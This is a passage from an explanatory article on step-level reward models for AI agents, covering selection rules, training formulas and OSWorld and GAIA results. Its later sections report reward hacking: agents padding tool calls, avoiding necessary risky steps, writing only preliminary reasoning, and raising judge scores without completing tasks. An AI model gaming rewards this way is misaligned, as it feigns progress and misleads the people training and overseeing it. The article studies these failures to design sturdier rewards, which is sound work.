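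Suppose the airline's agent attempts the rebooking twice, on a day when one later flight costs only $90 extra. In the shorter run, the agent looks up the booking, searches for flights, then hands the customer over to a colleague without making an offer. These steps are labeled +1, +1 and 0. In the longer run, which takes ten steps, the agent misreads a price, later corrects the mistake, and ends by booking the later flight. The labels are six +1s, two 0s and two −1s.

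| Rule | Short run | Long run | Run chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of +1 labels | 2 | 6 | Long |
| Share of +1 labels | 67% | 60% | Short |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | Long |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.40 | Short |
| Minimum | 0 | −1 | Short |
| Outcome filter, then share of +1 | Rejected as a failure | 60% | Long |

The count and the sum pick the successful run only because it is longer. If the short run had been a correct booking and the long one a failure, the first five rules would have chosen the same runs, since none of them uses the result. The sum stops favouring length once a run has more −1 than +1 labels, because adding steps with the same mix of labels then lowers it.

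With three-valued labels, scoring a run by its lowest step score mostly produces ties, because every run with a −1 gets the same score. Continuous scores from a PRM break the ties but put long runs at a disadvantage. If a PRM gives a very low score to a random 5% of sound steps, a faultless three-step run has a 14% chance of getting at least one such score, and a faultless 15-step run has a 54% chance.

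There are rules in between. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, combine the estimated probabilities p_t that a mathematical solution has gone wrong by step t:

Σ_t w_t p_t, with w_t = e^{p_t/α} / Σ_j e^{p_j/α}.

A small α gives nearly all the weight to the worst value, and a large α approaches the plain average. For the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.30, while the formula gives 0.44 at α = 1 and 0.86 at α = 0.2. Jia and colleagues use this formula to train a PRM from final answers alone. When they put all the weight on the worst value, the PRM became an outcome model that made meaningful predictions only at the last step.

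These methods assume that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. This assumption fails when an agent makes a mistake and later repairs it, unless the judge stops counting the mistake after the repair.

### Best-of-8 on GAIA

Fan and colleagues compared four rules for choosing among eight runs per task on GAIA, the set of research questions. The outcome rule keeps the first run that the judge predicts was successful. The two-stage rule uses the step labels to choose among all the runs predicted to be successful.

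| Judge | Two-stage | Outcome only | Share of +1 | Number of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 43.4% | 37.7% | 47.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 50.9% | 35.9% | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 47.2% | 45.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 49.1% |

Majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no judge, scored 49.1%. A perfect selector would have scored 77.4%, because none of the eight runs succeeded on the remaining tasks. The paper's table labels the five models "generators", but its next table lists three of them with the same scores as "step evaluators". All five also have the same majority-voting and perfect-selector scores, so they most likely judged the same runs.

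Fan and colleagues conclude that the two-stage rule consistently improves performance, and it does beat the outcome rule and the count with every judge. But with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 as the judge, it scores 43.4%, below both majority voting and the share of +1 labels, which scores 47.2%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it only ties with majority voting.

All the scores are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had 53 tasks. If so, the two-stage rule beats the outcome rule by 3, 8, 1, 4 and 1 tasks, going down the table. Even if the four-task lead came from four gains and no losses, chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. The two-stage rule came out ahead with all five judges, which is some further evidence for it, though they probably judged the same runs.

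The outcome rule is also a weak baseline, since it breaks ties by taking whichever run came first. A judge that estimated each run's probability of success, or a vote among the passing runs, might gain as much without step labels.

Choosing trajectories by their share of +1 labels beat choosing by the number of +1 labels with every judge, by two to four tasks. Length probably explains this. AgentProcessBench's own failed GAIA runs are about twice as long as the successful ones, and judges give +1 too readily. By the human labels, the average success has 3.2 helpful steps and the average failure has 2.1, so the count should work when the labels are accurate. A judge that gave +1 to half the steps of the average failure would count 3.9 helpful steps there, more than the average success has by the human labels. On BFCL, where failed runs are shorter than successful ones, the count might work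 better.

Better step judgments seem to help with selection on other tasks, based on the Best-of-8 check for ToolPRMBench. But a rule tuned on one source could do badly on another.

### Selecting with and without error propagation

Fan and colleagues repeated the two-stage selection with three judges that gave local labels.

| Judge | Outcome only | Two-stage, errors carried forward | Two-stage, local labels | Change | Change in tasks (inferred) |
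|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 52.8% | +3.7 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% | −13.2 | −7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 52.8% | −5.7 | −3 |

With local labels, the two stronger judges did worse than they would have by ignoring the steps. Some runs that reach the second stage are failures that the judge wrongly passed, and local labels make these runs look better than they are, as they did with the original rebooking.

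Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps when the judge can reliably recognise a cascade of errors. The results fit this explanation, but the changes of two and three tasks are too small to support it, so the evidence is mainly the seven-task drop. Because the judge gives its verdict on the run in the same answer as its step labels, removing the rule may also have changed which runs passed the first stage.

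### Where a step score enters training

In GRPO, run i in a group of attempts at the same task gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where R_i is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every action in the run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Step scores can enter through the run's reward, in which case all its steps still share one advantage, or through a separate term for each step.

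SeekJudge, the judge of computer-use agents from Wan and colleagues, puts them into the run's reward. For a run of N_i steps,

R_i = S_i + (2/N_i) Σ_k s_{i,k},

where S_i is a graded verdict on the whole run and s_{i,k} is the score of step k. The step scores lie between −0.15 and +0.15, so they can shift the reward by at most 0.3. Take a ten-step run with two milestones at +0.15, one wrong action at −0.15 and seven neutral steps. The scores average 0.015 and add 0.03 to the reward. Their main effect is to separate runs with similar verdicts.

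The adaptive-group method from Shang and colleagues gives each step its own advantage. It standardises the products of action and subgoal scores over all steps in the group of attempts, which gives P_{i,t}, and adds them to the outcome advantage:

A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.5 P_{i,t}.

Suppose the failed rebooking has an outcome advantage of −0.6. If P is +0.8 for the booking look-up, −1.5 for the misread price and +1.4 for the baggage answer, the three steps get advantages of −0.2, −1.35 and +0.1. Training then discourages the misreading far more than the look-up, and slightly encourages the baggage answer even though the run failed.

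When every attempt at a task fails, the outcome advantages are all zero and the training signal comes entirely from the step scores. Step scores can help most on these tasks, but the outcomes provide no check on whether the scores are right.

### Results against outcome-only training

Wan and colleagues trained two small computer-use models on tasks from OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks with programs that check the result. They trained each model separately for Chrome, the presentation editor Impress and operating-system tasks, then tested it on other tasks of the same kind. Training with SeekJudge instead of the checking program's pass-or-fail result raised test success from 22.9% to 28.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 30.2% to 31.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The average gain of 3.3 percentage points is 2.9 times its standard error.

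Success on the training tasks, however, was higher with the program's verdict than with SeekJudge. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 56.2% compared with 48.9%, so the model seems to have learned more that was specific to those tasks from the program's verdict.

Much of the gain could come from SeekJudge's graded verdict rather than the step scores. Wan and colleagues separated the two effects only for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Impress. The last row gives the results for a variant that also scores each step.

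| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Program's pass or fail | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded verdict | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded verdict and mean step score | 38.8% |
| SeekJudge, the same plus each step's own score | 40.3% |

The mean step score adds 5.2 points to the graded verdict but only 2.9 to the simpler pass-or-fail verdict. Repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the 5.2-point gain is only suggestive.

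Giving each step its own score did not help reliably elsewhere. On operating-system tasks, it lowered test success by 10.0 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and raised it by 10.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Averaged over the three kinds of task, success fell by 3.4 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and rose by 0.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Wan and colleagues left step-specific credit to future work.

Shang and colleagues had more success with it. They also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld, with the spreadsheet program Calc in place of the operating-system tasks. These are averages over three runs:

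| Training | Chrome | Impress | Calc | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| Outcome only | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| Outcome and SeekJudge's step scores | 38.3% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 31.4% |
| Outcome and adaptive-group step scores | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

The paper also reports single-run results, in which the overall gain over outcome-only training is 4.9 points, compared with 4.1 in the three-run averages. The single-run results are higher in every cell, which would be unlikely if the runs had been picked at random, so the averages are safer to rely on.

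The third row uses SeekJudge's scores step by step, which is not how Wan and colleagues recommend using them. Its one-point gain is consistent with their own weak results for step-specific credit. The adaptive-group method may do better because its scores are more accurate or because it standardises them separately from the outcome. The comparison with SeekJudge suggests that the scores are the reason, since the rest of the update is the same in both rows. The scores also come from a 27-billion-parameter model judging a seven-billion-parameter agent, so some of the benefit may depend on having a much stronger judge.

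### How an agent can exploit step rewards

An agent can collect step rewards without doing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a web agent that earns points for each form field it fills. It may learn to fill fields repeatedly and never submit the form. The airline's agent could likewise keep looking up the same booking if each look-up earned a point.

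*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) measured this kind of padding in a model that learned to use chemistry tools. One version of the reward counted how many of the required tool calls the model made and ignored any extra ones. With this reward, the model made 18.3 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of its attempts, it used up its budget of calls without giving an answer. When the reward also took account of how many of the calls were needed, the model averaged within 0.1 calls of the required number and always finished.

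The opposite failure is to avoid steps that are risky but necessary. Suppose the rebooking agent misreads prices 60% of the time. If it quotes the right price, the quote and the next three steps earn +1 each. If it quotes the wrong one, the error-propagation rule gives all four steps −1. The expected total for trying is

0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8,

whereas handing the customer over to a colleague scores 0. An agent trained on the sum would learn to hand her over. An outcome reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure would favour trying, because a 40% chance is better than none.

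*S1-VL* (2026) reports that a model meant to examine scientific images with tools learned never to call them. Its reward for the quality of tool use gave full marks when it made no calls. The developers fixed this by giving zero for no calls, full marks for one and gradually less for additional calls. However, this scheme would penalise an agent on any task that needs several calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead penalises only the calls beyond a budget that grows with the number the task requires.

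These rewards follow simple formulas, so their loopholes are easier to see than those of a language model judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a judge that rewards coding agents for repeatedly fixing and retrying, which an agent could exploit by running the same test command several times. To counter this, the paper adds a second, rule-based score for each tool call, which is −1 for behaviour such as pointless repetition and 0 otherwise. Because this score is never positive, an agent cannot gain from it by adding steps.

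### Counting only the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the exploitation to the standard practice of crediting an action with the sum of all later rewards. If step scores lie between −1 and +1, the sum for a 50-step run can range from −50 to +50, so an agent can raise its total more by adding steps than by improving them.

They propose to use the minimum. Let r_t be the PRM's score for step t of an n-step run, and let w be the step with the lowest score. The return for step t is then

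G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w.

With invented PRM scores for the failed rebooking, the two kinds of return are:

| Step | What the agent does | PRM score | Sum from here on | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| 2 | Searches, but the search times out | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 3 | Searches again and gets results | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
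| 4 | Misreads the surcharge | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| 5 | Asks for consent | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | Books the change | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 7 | Answers the baggage question | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 8 | Reports the wrong charge | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

If the agent added five more baggage answers at 0.5 each, the sum for the misreading would rise from −0.1 to 2.4, but the minimum rule would still give the misreading −0.8. Cheng and colleagues approximate this rule by multiplying each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, which leaves the rest of the training code unchanged.

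The experiments used mathematics problems and a PRM trained on PRM800K. Summing the step scores made training collapse almost at once. The PRM gave high scores to the opening steps, where the model thought about the problem, and low scores to faulty steps in the solution. The model learned to write only the thinking and leave the problem unsolved, avoiding the steps that risked low scores. The minimum rule matched the performance of training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps. Combining the minimum rule with final-answer checks on a tenth of the data produced the best model.

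The minimum rule does not prevent every exploit. Cheng and colleagues also describe models that produced answers with only one step or none, and they changed the baseline calculation to avoid rewarding such answers.

Agents raise further problems that short mathematical solutions do not. Suppose the agent misreads the surcharge, then notices and corrects it before the customer pays. The misreading is still the worst step, so the correction gets a return of 0, and every step up to the misreading gets the same penalty as in the failed run. The false receipt in step 8 also goes unpunished because a worse step came before it. A version for agents would need to stop penalizing mistakes that the agent repairs, while still penalizing separate mistakes.

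### Step rewards late in training

A judge's scores can help at first but do harm later. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge scoring every turn. They added these scores to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5, much as in the adaptive-group method.

The scores initially improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to look at the footage. But as training went on, its step rewards kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. It reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. In a second version, Zhao and colleagues reduced the weight on the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50, so only the outcome counted from then on.

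| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Outcome and step scores, fixed weight | Not above outcome only in three of four task types | 0.239 |
| Outcome and step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 |

Fine Cut tasks, which involve sound and transitions, are the longest of the four kinds, averaging more than 60 turns under outcome-only training. The other three kinds took 30 to 40 turns, and step scores brought little or no improvement on them, even with the reduced weight. This fits the idea that step scores matter most when an agent has to learn many actions from a single result.

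Fine Cut is also scored differently, which weakens that interpretation. Its outcome score comes entirely from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas a program supplies all or part of the score for the other tasks. The two judges are different models from the same family, so an agent that learned to get high scores from one may have got high scores from the other too.

An independent check during training can reveal when an agent is learning to score higher with the judge without completing more tasks. Wan and colleagues judged each training run of Qwen3-VL-8B with both the reward model and OSWorld's checking program. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate under SeekJudge rose by 13.7 points, of which the program confirmed 9.5. Under CUAJudge, an earlier judge, it rose by 30.1 points, of which the program confirmed only 5.1. CUAJudge gives a single verdict per run, so the problem is not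 confined to step rewards. Some of the unconfirmed gain may be real, because checking programs make mistakes. In a blind review of 71 other runs where a model judge and a program disagreed, a person agreed with the model 48 times.

Developers can also restrict which runs receive step rewards. *What Broke & Why* advises giving them only when the agent reaches the real goal, so that padding a failed run earns no reward. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) does almost the reverse. It uses step-level progress only to rank failed runs by how close they came, since a successful run has already met every requirement. Rewarding steps only in successful runs is harder to exploit, but it teaches the agent nothing on tasks it never completes. Ranking failed runs still provides a signal on those tasks, but an agent can exploit it by learning to look close to success.
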